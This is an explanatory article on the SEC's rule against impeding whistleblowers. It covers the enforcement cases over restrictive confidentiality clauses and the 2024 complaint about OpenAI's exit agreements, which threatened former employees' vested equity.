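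A company's report to a state and its presentation to investors can differ without either being false, because the report may cover one model while the presentation describes the whole company. But if an executive claims that incident reporting covers "all" the company's systems, and the state report describes it for only one family of models, someone can check that claim. Some of the most useful records will be confidential, so outsiders will not be able to compare them. An employee who has seen both documents could point the SEC to the difference.

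### Is securities law a substitute for safety law?

Many people who want AI regulation consider securities law a poor substitute because it protects investors, not the people an AI system might harm. A risk to the public is material only to the extent that it might affect the value of the company's shares, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Because a company can't lose more than it has, an investor may see little difference between a disaster that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million.

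Securities law may encourage companies to say less. Pao, Waxman and Piroli expect companies to start describing their AI more broadly and less precisely, since precise claims are easier to challenge in court. An AI company could respond to a securities case by deleting its safety commitments instead of keeping them. Laws requiring specific safety reports limit this problem, but they have to come from outside securities law.

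Securities law is already in force, applies across the United States, and covers private companies whenever they sell shares. The SEC can demand internal documents and pays insiders who help. Punishing false safety claims also makes honest ones more credible, so a company that does run expensive tests benefits more from saying so.

Theranos partly supports the reply, because its unreliable blood tests endangered patients as well as investors' money. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. If she had told investors the truth about the machines and they had invested anyway, neither the SEC nor the prosecutors would have had a case on their behalf, but patients would have been in just as much danger.

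## Which contract terms does the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers forbid?

Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids a company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an employee from communicating with the agency. The SEC has penalised companies for five kinds of term: those that ban employees from talking to outsiders, require them to ask or notify the company first, let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves, make them give up whistleblower awards, or make them declare that they have filed no complaint.

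The SEC's rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids any person to "take any action to impede an individual" from talking directly to SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a conversation.

### "No person"

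The rule applies to individuals and to both public and private companies, so it binds a private AI laboratory. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. One of the agency's regional directors said that "both private and public companies" must not discourage employees from talking to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* called this the first such case against a private company, but the SEC had already used the rule in 2019 against Collector's Coffee, a private collectibles company that had tried to silence its investors. The Monolith case may still be the first against a private company over employees' separation agreements.

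A manager can also break the rule personally. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a set of answers from the staff of its whistleblower office, gives the example of a company president who, during an SEC investigation, threatened to fire employees who spoke to the agency.

The rule protects "an individual", which includes many people who are not employees. The SEC charged a Connecticut broker under the rule for agreeing to return a customer's money only if she promised not to discuss the matter with the SEC or the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In September 2024, a broker-dealer and two investment advisers paid a combined $240,000 for impeding their clients, according to National Law Review. BCLP's *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* (2024) describes further cases that month involving agreements with contractors. A freelancer who labels data or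 tests models for an AI company therefore has the same protection under this rule as an employed engineer.

### "Any action to impede"

Most cases concern contracts, but the SEC staff warn that a code of conduct, compliance manual or training course can also break the rule. An act can break it even when no document is involved. In one case, an employee of a technology company raised concerns that it was overstating its number of paying customers. A co-founder, David Hansen, cut off the employee's access to the company's computer systems. Someone then used passwords saved on the employee's work laptop to get into the employee's private e-mail, file storage and social media accounts.

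The SEC does not have to show that a contract term kept anyone quiet. In its cases against the engineering company KBR and the shoe retailer Foot Locker, the SEC said it knew of nobody whom the company's wording had stopped from reporting. In its case against the investment firm D. E. Shaw, it knew of one former employee who had at first held back. The rule's wording supports this approach because it forbids an action "to impede" without requiring that the action succeed. The approach is also practical, because people who obey an unlawful clause don't tell the SEC about it. If the SEC had to prove silence, the rule would be very hard to enforce against the most effective clauses.

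A company can also break the rule without knowing it. The SEC called D. E. Shaw's violation wilful, but explained that under the law on investment advisers this meant only that the firm knew what it was doing.

### "Communicating directly with the Commission staff"

"Directly" means that the employee can contact the SEC without going through the company. Many SEC investigators are lawyers, and legal ethics rules generally restrict lawyers from contacting people at an organisation that has its own lawyer in the matter. If a director, officer or employee contacts the SEC first, a second paragraph of the rule, 21F-17(b), allows SEC staff to reply to that person without asking the company's lawyers.

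The rule covers reports of "possible" violations, so a researcher who thinks an investor presentation misstated a model's test results doesn't have to prove fraud before calling the SEC. The company also cannot defend a clause that impedes such a call by showing that the presentation was accurate.

### The exception for lawyers' confidences

The rule exempts agreements about information that a lawyer or client obtained through legal advice. A company may therefore enforce a confidentiality agreement that bars its in-house lawyer from giving a client's secrets to the SEC. But the law firm Hinshaw explains that the lawyer may still disclose them if the client waives the privilege, or in the few cases where professional rules allow it.

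For everyone else at an AI company, the exception matters less than it may seem. If an engineer receives an e-mail from the company's lawyer assessing whether a safety claim could mislead investors, the company can probably insist that the e-mail stay confidential. But the test results the lawyer discussed are facts, and a company cannot make facts privileged by sending them to its lawyer.

The exception also covers only legal advice. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said in a footnote that it did not mean to stop professional or religious bodies from disciplining a psychiatrist or priest who breaks a confidence. JD Supra's *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC’s Whistleblower Rule?* calls it "inexplicable" that the rule itself contains no such exception. The criticism is fair, but the omission will rarely affect anyone at an AI company.

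### Five terms and what they cost

The wording in the second column below is invented, but each term is of a kind that the SEC has penalised.

| Forbidden term | How it might read | SEC order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | "You will not disclose company information to any outsider." | D. E. Shaw, 2023 | $10 million, which also covers the declaration below |
| Consent or notice | "Ask the legal department before you discuss this interview." | KBR, 2015 | $130,000 |
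| Answers only | "You may reply if a regulator contacts you." | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | $18 million |
| Award waiver | "You give up any payment from a government agency." | Monolith, 2023 | $225,000 |
| | | Foot Locker, 2026 | $148,000 |
| Declaration | "You confirm that you have filed no complaint." | D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Part of the $10 million |

All these companies settled, and none of them admitted the SEC's findings about what it had done.

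### A ban on talking to any outsider

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023), the firm made new employees sign a confidentiality agreement from at least 2011 until 2019. It barred them, even after they left, from disclosing anything they learned at work that could reasonably be expected to harm the firm if outsiders found out. That would include evidence of fraud. The agreement allowed disclosure if the firm authorised it or if a law or official order required it, but it made no exception for someone who went to the SEC voluntarily.

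An AI company's NDA can violate the rule even if its only purpose is to protect the model weights. The company can keep the NDA if it adds an exception for reports to the SEC.

D. E. Shaw tried to correct the problem. In March 2017 it e-mailed all its staff that nothing in its agreements prevented them from giving information to regulators without telling the firm. It changed its internal policies at the same time and made employees acknowledge the main ones every year. But it did not add the exception to its employment agreement until April 2019, or to its form for departing employees until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The accurate e-mail and policies did not excuse the two years in which the employment agreement still contained the ban. The SEC's position makes sense for former employees, since they are more likely to have kept the contract than an old e-mail.

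### Asking or telling the company first

The SEC brought its first case over a restrictive confidentiality agreement against KBR. When KBR investigated staff complaints, including complaints of possible securities violations, its investigators had witnesses sign a form at the start of the interview. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), witnesses agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject without permission from the company's legal department, and accepted that KBR could dismiss them if they did. The legal department could therefore veto reports that it would have to defend KBR against.

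A company often has good reason to keep an internal investigation quiet, for instance to stop witnesses from matching their stories. An AI laboratory interviewing its staff after a security breach would have the same reason. It can ask them not to talk to colleagues or reporters if the confidentiality form they sign leaves them free to go to the SEC. KBR rewrote its form to allow reports to the SEC and agreed to try to contact employees in the United States who had signed the old one since August 2011.

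The SEC also objects to terms that require people to notify the company, even if they don't need its permission. In 2022 it charged the security company Brink's over terms that required people to notify the company or get its approval before going to the SEC. In 2023 it charged the video game company Activision Blizzard, whose separation agreements expressly allowed reports to government agencies but required former employees to tell the company if an agency asked them for information about a complaint. Congress deliberately allowed whistleblowers to hide their identity from their employer, which they can't do if they have to notify it.

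### Permission to answer but not to call

According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and advisory business, regularly asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release from March 2020 to July 2023. The releases affected hundreds of clients and required them to keep the settlement, the facts behind it and their account confidential. Clients could answer the SEC's enquiries but could not contact the agency on their own initiative.

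The SEC acknowledged that the firm had itself reported several of the disputes, according to Debevoise (2024). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the order never said the settlements concerned violations of securities law. On that reading, the SEC objected to the general wording of the release and did not need to find that the release had concealed a particular offence.

A contract that lets employees answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first is of little use to a whistleblower programme, because the SEC can only question people it already knows about. An employee who obeyed it would also usually be ineligible for an award, since a tip sent after the SEC has asked them for information does not normally count as voluntary.

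### Giving up the award

Monolith's separation agreements let former employees take part in government investigations but barred them from recovering money as a result. The clause, quoted in National Law Review, excluded "money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" awarded by an agency. Twenty-two people signed the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News. In setting the penalty, the SEC considered that Monolith had since told former employees they could accept awards.

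On 9 September 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies that had used award waivers and other restrictive terms. The penalties ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare. The others, according to Newsday, were $692,250 for AppFolio, $399,750 for a.k.a. Brands, $312,000 for TransUnion, $156,000 for LSB Industries and $75,000 for IDEX. KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* reports a total of more than $3 million.

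Foot Locker's clause was much like Monolith's. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found that about 148 departing employees signed it between July 2020 and June 2024 in return for severance pay. They included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are among those most likely to see a securities violation. Foot Locker had begun removing the waiver from its templates in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but overlooked some of them for another three months.

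Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calls the Foot Locker settlement the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. It also appears to be the most recent order under the rule. The case shows that the new leadership still treats an award waiver as a violation, even when there is no underlying fraud, but one small case does not show that the agency is as active as it was in 2024.

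### Declaring that no complaint exists

The last of the five terms is a statement that a departing employee has filed no complaint against the firm with any government agency. It can deter reporting even though it only concerns the past. From 2011 to 2023, D. E. Shaw required about 400 departing employees to sign such a statement or lose deferred pay and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars. An employee who had already gone to the SEC could either sign a false statement or refuse, which would forfeit the money and make the firm suspicious. An employee who was still deciding whether to report knew that reporting would lead to this choice. The SEC noted that the people who had to sign were generally those who had seen more of the firm's confidential information.

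In September 2023, the SEC objected to a similar declaration in the separation agreements of the property company CBRE (Goodwin, 2023). In January 2025, it acted against two affiliated investment advisers, both called Two Sigma, which had demanded one from nearly 300 departing employees. The advisers settled for $90 million, but the SEC's main accusation was that they had failed to fix known weaknesses in their investment models. Outten & Golden's account is misleading because it links the settlement to the separation agreements, and the declaration can't account for the whole sum.

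### A defective clause and a sound one

Suppose that an AI company puts this invented paragraph in its separation agreement:

> You will not disclose information about our models, tests or finances to any outsider. You may report illegal conduct to a government agency if you notify the legal department first. You give up any money that results from your report.

The second sentence looks like a carve-out, but the duty to notify the company breaks the rule, and so does the award waiver that follows. The company could keep the first sentence and replace the other two:

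> Nothing in this agreement or in company policy stops you from reporting possible violations of law to the SEC or any other government agency, giving it documents or answering its questions. You do not need permission and do not have to tell us. You may accept any award. This paragraph overrides any term that conflicts with it.

The new paragraph covers both starting a conversation with the SEC and replying to one, the distinction at issue in the J.P. Morgan case. It mentions company policy because the SEC reads a company's documents together. The brokerage firm Guggenheim Securities had a code of conduct that let employees report to the government, but its compliance manual forbade them to contact a regulator without approval and said that the stricter policy applied when two policies conflicted. The SEC charged the firm in 2021.

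The company might reasonably add that the paragraph does not cover its lawyers' privileged advice unless the law permits disclosure. D. E. Shaw's revised contract has a similar limit. The rule prescribes no wording, so a company cannot be certain that a given carve-out will satisfy the SEC. But the company loses very little by including this one, since the NDA still bars the employee from giving the same information to a competitor or a newspaper.

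### Why permission to report does not cure an award waiver

The sentence about awards is necessary because the right to report is separate from the right to be paid for reporting. Foot Locker's agreement said that employees could file a charge with the SEC or take part in its investigations, but that they gave up any award. These statements are consistent, so a careful employee would correctly read the wording as allowing the report but not the award. A general statement that "nothing in this agreement prevents you from reporting" would not change that reading.

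The SEC reasons that Congress chose monetary awards to encourage people to report misconduct, so a company that takes away the award makes reporting harder. A senior engineer who would risk a career for a possible $3 million award may well stay silent if there is no award.

The wording that KBR adopted in 2015 was adequate on the points at issue in its case. It said employees could report to any government agency without getting the company's permission or notifying it. It did not mention awards, because KBR's form had no award waiver. An AI company that copied this wording into a separation agreement containing an award waiver would still be breaking the rule.

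### What the rule leaves out

The rule protects only communication with the SEC's staff about securities law. A company can forbid an employee to talk to a journalist, a member of Congress, a state AI regulator or an outside safety researcher without breaking the rule, though other laws may protect some of those conversations. A non-disparagement clause breaks the rule only if it covers what the employee tells the SEC.

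SEC staff say that only the SEC can bring an enforcement action under the rule, and an employee has no clear right to sue a former employer just for using a forbidden term. The employee can send the agreement to the SEC as a tip and hope that it acts, as the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements did in 2024.

A tip about a forbidden term can in principle earn an award, but the penalty usually does not exceed the required $1 million. Of the seven companies penalized in September 2024, only Acadia paid more than that, and an award in its case could have reached about $416,000. Awards could have reached $3 million in D. E. Shaw's case and $5.4 million in J.P. Morgan's. Someone who reported the clauses at KBR, Monolith or Foot Locker could not have earned an award. Debevoise calculates that Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement, and at that rate a company would need more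 than 1,000 unlawful agreements before anyone could claim an award. The penalty for a forbidden term can still help a whistleblower reach the threshold if the SEC charges fraud in the same action, because the sanctions in an action are added together.

### Did Congress give the SEC this power?

The prohibition on impeding a report comes from an SEC rule, not from Section 21F itself. The SEC issued the rule under its general power to make rules that carry out the section, and Collector's Coffee challenged the prohibition in court.

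In 2015, the company and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, made investors promise not to contact any government body in order to prompt an investigation. In 2017, they settled a dispute with two investors on terms that barred the investors from initiating any communication with the SEC but let them comply with a subpoena. When the SEC contacted the investors, their lawyer said the agreement prevented them from speaking voluntarily, according to Kramer Levin. The investors then answered a subpoena, and the company sued them for breaching the agreement and told other investors about the lawsuit.

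The defendants argued that the SEC had exceeded its authority because Section 21F deals with whistleblowers who are employees, while the rule applies to any "person". They also argued that the rule violated the First Amendment, and that they could not have broken it because none of the investors had ever worked for them. The court rejected the argument about the SEC's authority in July 2021, relying on the statute's definition of a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information, as JD Supra's *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* reports. That November, Judge Marrero (2021) confirmed in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* that the rule was valid and held that the defendants had broken it. He found this easy to decide because they had written the ban, sued to enforce it and publicised the suit.

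A jury later found that the company and Kontilai had committed securities fraud. The Manhattan federal trial court's *Final Judgment* (S.D.N.Y., 2025) is based on that verdict and on the ruling about the whistleblower rule. Kontilai said in April 2025 that he would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jackie Robinson Memorabilia Fraud Rulings Teed Up for Appeal* (2025).

The question is still open in other courts, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind them and companies nearly always settle instead of testing the rule. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which may help a future challenger. Bishop notes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone. A challenger would have the best chance in a case unrelated to employment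 or investment, such as a quarrel between neighbours. An AI company that silences its own staff would have a weak case, since even the defendants in *Collector's Coffee* accepted that Section 21F was about employees.

### Punishing words that hurt nobody

Lawyers for companies also object to how the SEC uses the rule. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) describes the SEC's approach as "prophylactic", meaning that the agency acts against language that could discourage a report, even without evidence that it has done so. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* says something similar about standard separation agreements. Pillsbury considers the Foot Locker case notable because the SEC brought it even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had cooperated and corrected its agreements.

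The criticism has some force in Foot Locker's case. The company was removing the waiver on its own initiative, and a firm in the same position might conclude that correcting a mistake early brings little benefit. But the order suggests that Foot Locker did benefit. Monolith paid about $10,000 for each agreement, roughly ten times as much as Foot Locker. The SEC does not publish a formula, however, and other differences between the two may explain the gap.

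The criticism is weaker as an objection to the rule itself. The SEC has found real effects when it was in a position to see them. One person at D. E. Shaw held back at first from talking to the SEC, and a lawyer for Collector's Coffee's investors cited their agreement as a reason not to talk to it. Companies can avoid the problem by adding a few sentences to their contracts, and they have known since 2015 that the SEC enforces the rule. An award waiver is particularly hard to excuse as careless drafting, because somebody had to decide to include it.

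Other critics think the SEC is too lenient. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* argues that each signed contract is a separate violation and that the SEC should impose the full penalty for each, which it puts at $510,962 or $1,116,140. Even at the lower figure, D. E. Shaw would have owed more than $204 million for its roughly 400 releases. That seems excessive for a firm that had already told its staff they were free to report. But the $10 million it paid was only about $25,000 per release, while some of the people who signed would have lost millions by refusing.

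## What did OpenAI's agreements say, and what came of the complaint to the SEC?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could keep equity they had already earned only if they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped this policy six days after the first news report about it. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke Rule 21F-17, but by December 2026 the SEC did not appear to have announced any action over them.

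### The exit agreement

The news site Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024. It described an agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and even from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign the agreement or violated it could lose all their vested equity (shares or similar rights already earned).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had refused to sign, saying he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company later. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was not free to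 say everything he knew.

Vox published many of the documents on 22 May. OpenAI had sent departing staff a letter saying they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity (OpenAI, 2024). The release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. It offered only the equity the employee had already earned, with no severance pay or other new benefit. Even after the employee signed, OpenAI could take the equity back and recover its legal costs if it later showed that the employee had broken the agreement.

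OpenAI also pressured people who hesitated to sign. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. A representative told another employee that refusing "could impact your equity". When a third person consulted a lawyer and still would not sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. Since OpenAI's shares had no public market, he might have been unable to sell for years. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

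### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman's and Kwon's signatures on the documents make these accounts harder to accept. In April 2023 Altman signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity. Under those papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove that he lied. Kwon is in a more awkward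 position because his signature was on the exit letter, which stated the release requirement in one plain sentence. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, but Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

Fortune (2025) reports a harsher view from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic. In a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. This is one person's accusation, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

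The leaked documents do not contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity. But the threat to do so could work without being carried out, and Vox found that most former employees gave in.

### OpenAI backs down

According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, or enforce their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. The equity promise therefore covered Kokotajlo too. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and was "incredibly sorry" for not doing so earlier.

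Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The company did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

It is also unclear how binding it was when OpenAI lifted the non-disparagement promise. A former employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was released from it by an informal e-mail, but pointed out that changing the original agreement required a document signed by both sides. The leaked release agreement does contain such a clause. Even so, OpenAI would probably struggle to persuade an arbitrator to punish someone for relying on the company's own written assurance.

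OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but it made no commitment.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says Kokotajlo's public account of his refusal started the conversations that brought the signatories together. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

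The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and to stop interfering with vested equity to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after those channels had failed.

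The SEC's rule could give them only a small part of this, because it does not cover warnings to the public.

### The complaint and the letter of 1 July

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the SEC in June. The complaint is not public, but a letter about it is. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent the letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July, urging an immediate investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, whistleblowers gave a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with reporters. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) was the first report on the letter.

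Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) summarises four alleged defects in the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements allegedly broke securities law.
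- Employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards.

Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. The leaked exit release mentions damages, court orders and the loss of equity, but not criminal prosecution, so this accusation must rest on another document.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a non-disclosure clause. They wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. They also asked for a fine for each improper agreement and an order to correct the "chilling effect" of the company's past practices.

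*Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) adds that the complaint included a request to investigate any misconduct that the agreements might have kept employees from disclosing. Kohn did not say what that misconduct was. Such an investigation could matter more to his clients than the contract terms, since penalties for fraud can be much larger than penalties for a bad clause.

Kohn argued that the SEC could still bring a case even if OpenAI had already changed its agreements. He pointed out that the SEC penalised KBR even though KBR had drafted its form before the Dodd-Frank Act and had agreed to correct it. Foot Locker's penalty supports his argument. Legal Dive also reports the argument that, even if the new agreements comply, the SEC should make OpenAI contact everyone who signed the old ones.

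He also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called on federal agencies to enforce existing law against AI-related harms. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The whistleblowers' case does not depend on the order, because Rule 21F-17 applies to an AI company as it does to any other business.

### OpenAI's reply and Grassley's questions

OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. It also said that rigorous debate about AI was essential and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

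Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July. He asked three questions and gave the company until 15 August to answer:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions, and could it provide the new agreements?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI let them?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

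The second question was central to the complaint. If employees had asked for permission to report and OpenAI had refused, the SEC would have strong evidence that the company used its agreements to block reports. If nobody had asked, employees may have felt free to report without permission, or they may have been too afraid to ask.

Grassley also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, as a reason its staff must be free to speak. OpenAI denied cutting corners but said the launch had been stressful for its teams.

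Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) gives OpenAI's response to the letter. A spokesperson said the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. Altman said OpenAI had also voided its right to cancel vested equity and had never used it. Grassley's spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had asked for.

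These answers deal well with the two practices that caused the scandal, the ban on criticism and the threat to equity. They don't specifically address award waivers or the alleged consent requirement, which matter more under the SEC's rule.

### How closely do the clauses match the SEC's earlier cases?

The whistleblowers attached agreements to their complaint, but those exhibits are secret. The leaked release is the best public evidence of what OpenAI's agreements said, and it may or may not be one of the exhibits. It supports some of the allegations better than others, partly because it states that nothing in it prevents the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency or taking part in its investigations. Press coverage mostly left out that sentence.

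| Alleged defect | What the leaked release says | Similar SEC case |
|---|---|---|
| Award waiver | The employee gives up money from agency proceedings | Monolith, Foot Locker |
| Consent | The chief operating officer must approve disclosures in writing, but the employee may inform agencies | KBR |
| Non-disparagement | The employee may not harm OpenAI's reputation, with an exception for legally protected rights | Brink's |
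| Secret agreement | The employee may show the terms only to close family and professional advisers, with some legal exceptions | J.P. Morgan Securities |

The award waiver is the closest match. The release let employees take part in an agency's investigation but made them give up "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for doing so. Another clause waived any recovery if an agency pursued claims on the employee's behalf. OpenAI could argue that neither clause affects SEC awards, because the SEC pays them from its own fund and does not bring its cases on behalf of the whistleblower. A lawyer might accept that argument, but an engineer with seven days to decide would probably conclude that they could no longer receive an award for reporting. The SEC penalised Monolith even though its clause did not mention SEC awards by name either.

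The allegation about consent is harder to prove from this document because OpenAI's release, unlike KBR's form, had an exception for government agencies. Read alone, the requirement for the chief operating officer's written consent looks much like KBR's requirement to ask the legal department. OpenAI's definition of proprietary information was also extremely broad and included its staffing, practices and "philosophies".

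The older confidentiality agreement, which employees signed on joining, may therefore be more important. The release said that this agreement was "unaffected" and remained in force. An exception that applies only to the release would not help an employee whose earlier contract banned disclosure to the SEC. If the older agreement had no exception of its own, OpenAI's whistleblower policy might not protect the company, just as D. E. Shaw's accurate policies did not excuse its employment contract.

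The non-disparagement clause applied to statements made to "any third party", which, read literally, includes the SEC. Besides the general permission to inform agencies, the clause had its own exception for protected rights and for obeying court or agency orders. The whistleblowers are right that the clause did not mention securities violations or the SEC, but whether the exceptions were clear enough is more debatable than Kohn's letter suggests.

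One term not among the four listed defects may be more open to challenge. It required an employee who received an order from a court or government agency to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing. Someone who received an SEC subpoena would have had to reveal that the agency had contacted them. The SEC penalised Activision Blizzard for a similar requirement. However, the leaked release does not contain a declaration like D. E. Shaw's that the employee has filed no complaint.

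Several facts that could decide the case are not public: the wording of the older confidentiality agreement, how many people signed each version, what the whistleblower policy said before May 2024, and whether OpenAI ever used its agreements to stop a report. The SEC would not have to prove that OpenAI used them this way, but doing so would probably increase the penalty.

The number of agreements would also affect whether the whistleblowers could receive an award, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. If OpenAI paid the same amount per agreement as Monolith, the sanctions would pass that threshold at about 100 agreements. At Foot Locker's rate, it would take more than 1,000.

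### Has the SEC acted?

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC said it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

The SEC does not appear to have settled with OpenAI since then. Its settlements of September 2024 and its Two Sigma case of January 2025 did not involve OpenAI. The law firm Debevoise described Foot Locker's settlement in 2026 as the first of its kind since that January, which implies that the SEC published no settlement with OpenAI in between. An undated press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still refers to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements. Grassley would have had reason to use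 a stronger word if the SEC had found a violation.

The SEC does not normally announce when it closes an investigation without charges, so its silence does not show that it ignored the complaint. It may have looked at the agreements, decided that OpenAI had corrected them adequately, and stopped. It may also have examined them in its separate inquiry into whether OpenAI misled investors.

The SEC could still bring a case. It generally has five years from a violation to seek a penalty, so for an agreement signed in spring 2024 it has until spring 2029. Foot Locker, for example, stopped using its last waivers in June 2024, and the SEC did not announce a settlement until 2026. But the SEC is bringing fewer cases than it did under Gensler, and OpenAI backed down early, which makes it a less attractive target.

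### What AI companies ask of staff now

US securities law does not generally require companies to publish their agreements with ordinary employees. Outsiders therefore learn about these agreements at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta largely from what the companies choose to release and what their staff leak.

OpenAI has posted one relevant form on its website, the *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*. Job applicants who sign it agree to take disputes to private arbitration, but government agencies can still investigate complaints and award remedies. It also states that OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who file a claim with an agency. These terms are better for the employee than the arbitration clause in the 2024 release, which allowed complaints to agencies but waived any resulting money from OpenAI. The form does not cover confidentiality, so it does not show whether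 OpenAI has corrected its NDA.

Equity can discourage criticism without any threat, as a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 showed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a researcher named Coxon left after four months and wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

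Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take equity Kokotajlo already had. A vesting period is a normal term of employment and does not by itself break the SEC's rule. But it gives an employee worried about safety a reason to stay until the next vesting date, and an employee who expects to stay has a reason to keep quiet in the meantime.

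## Why might an unenforceable agreement still keep an employee silent?

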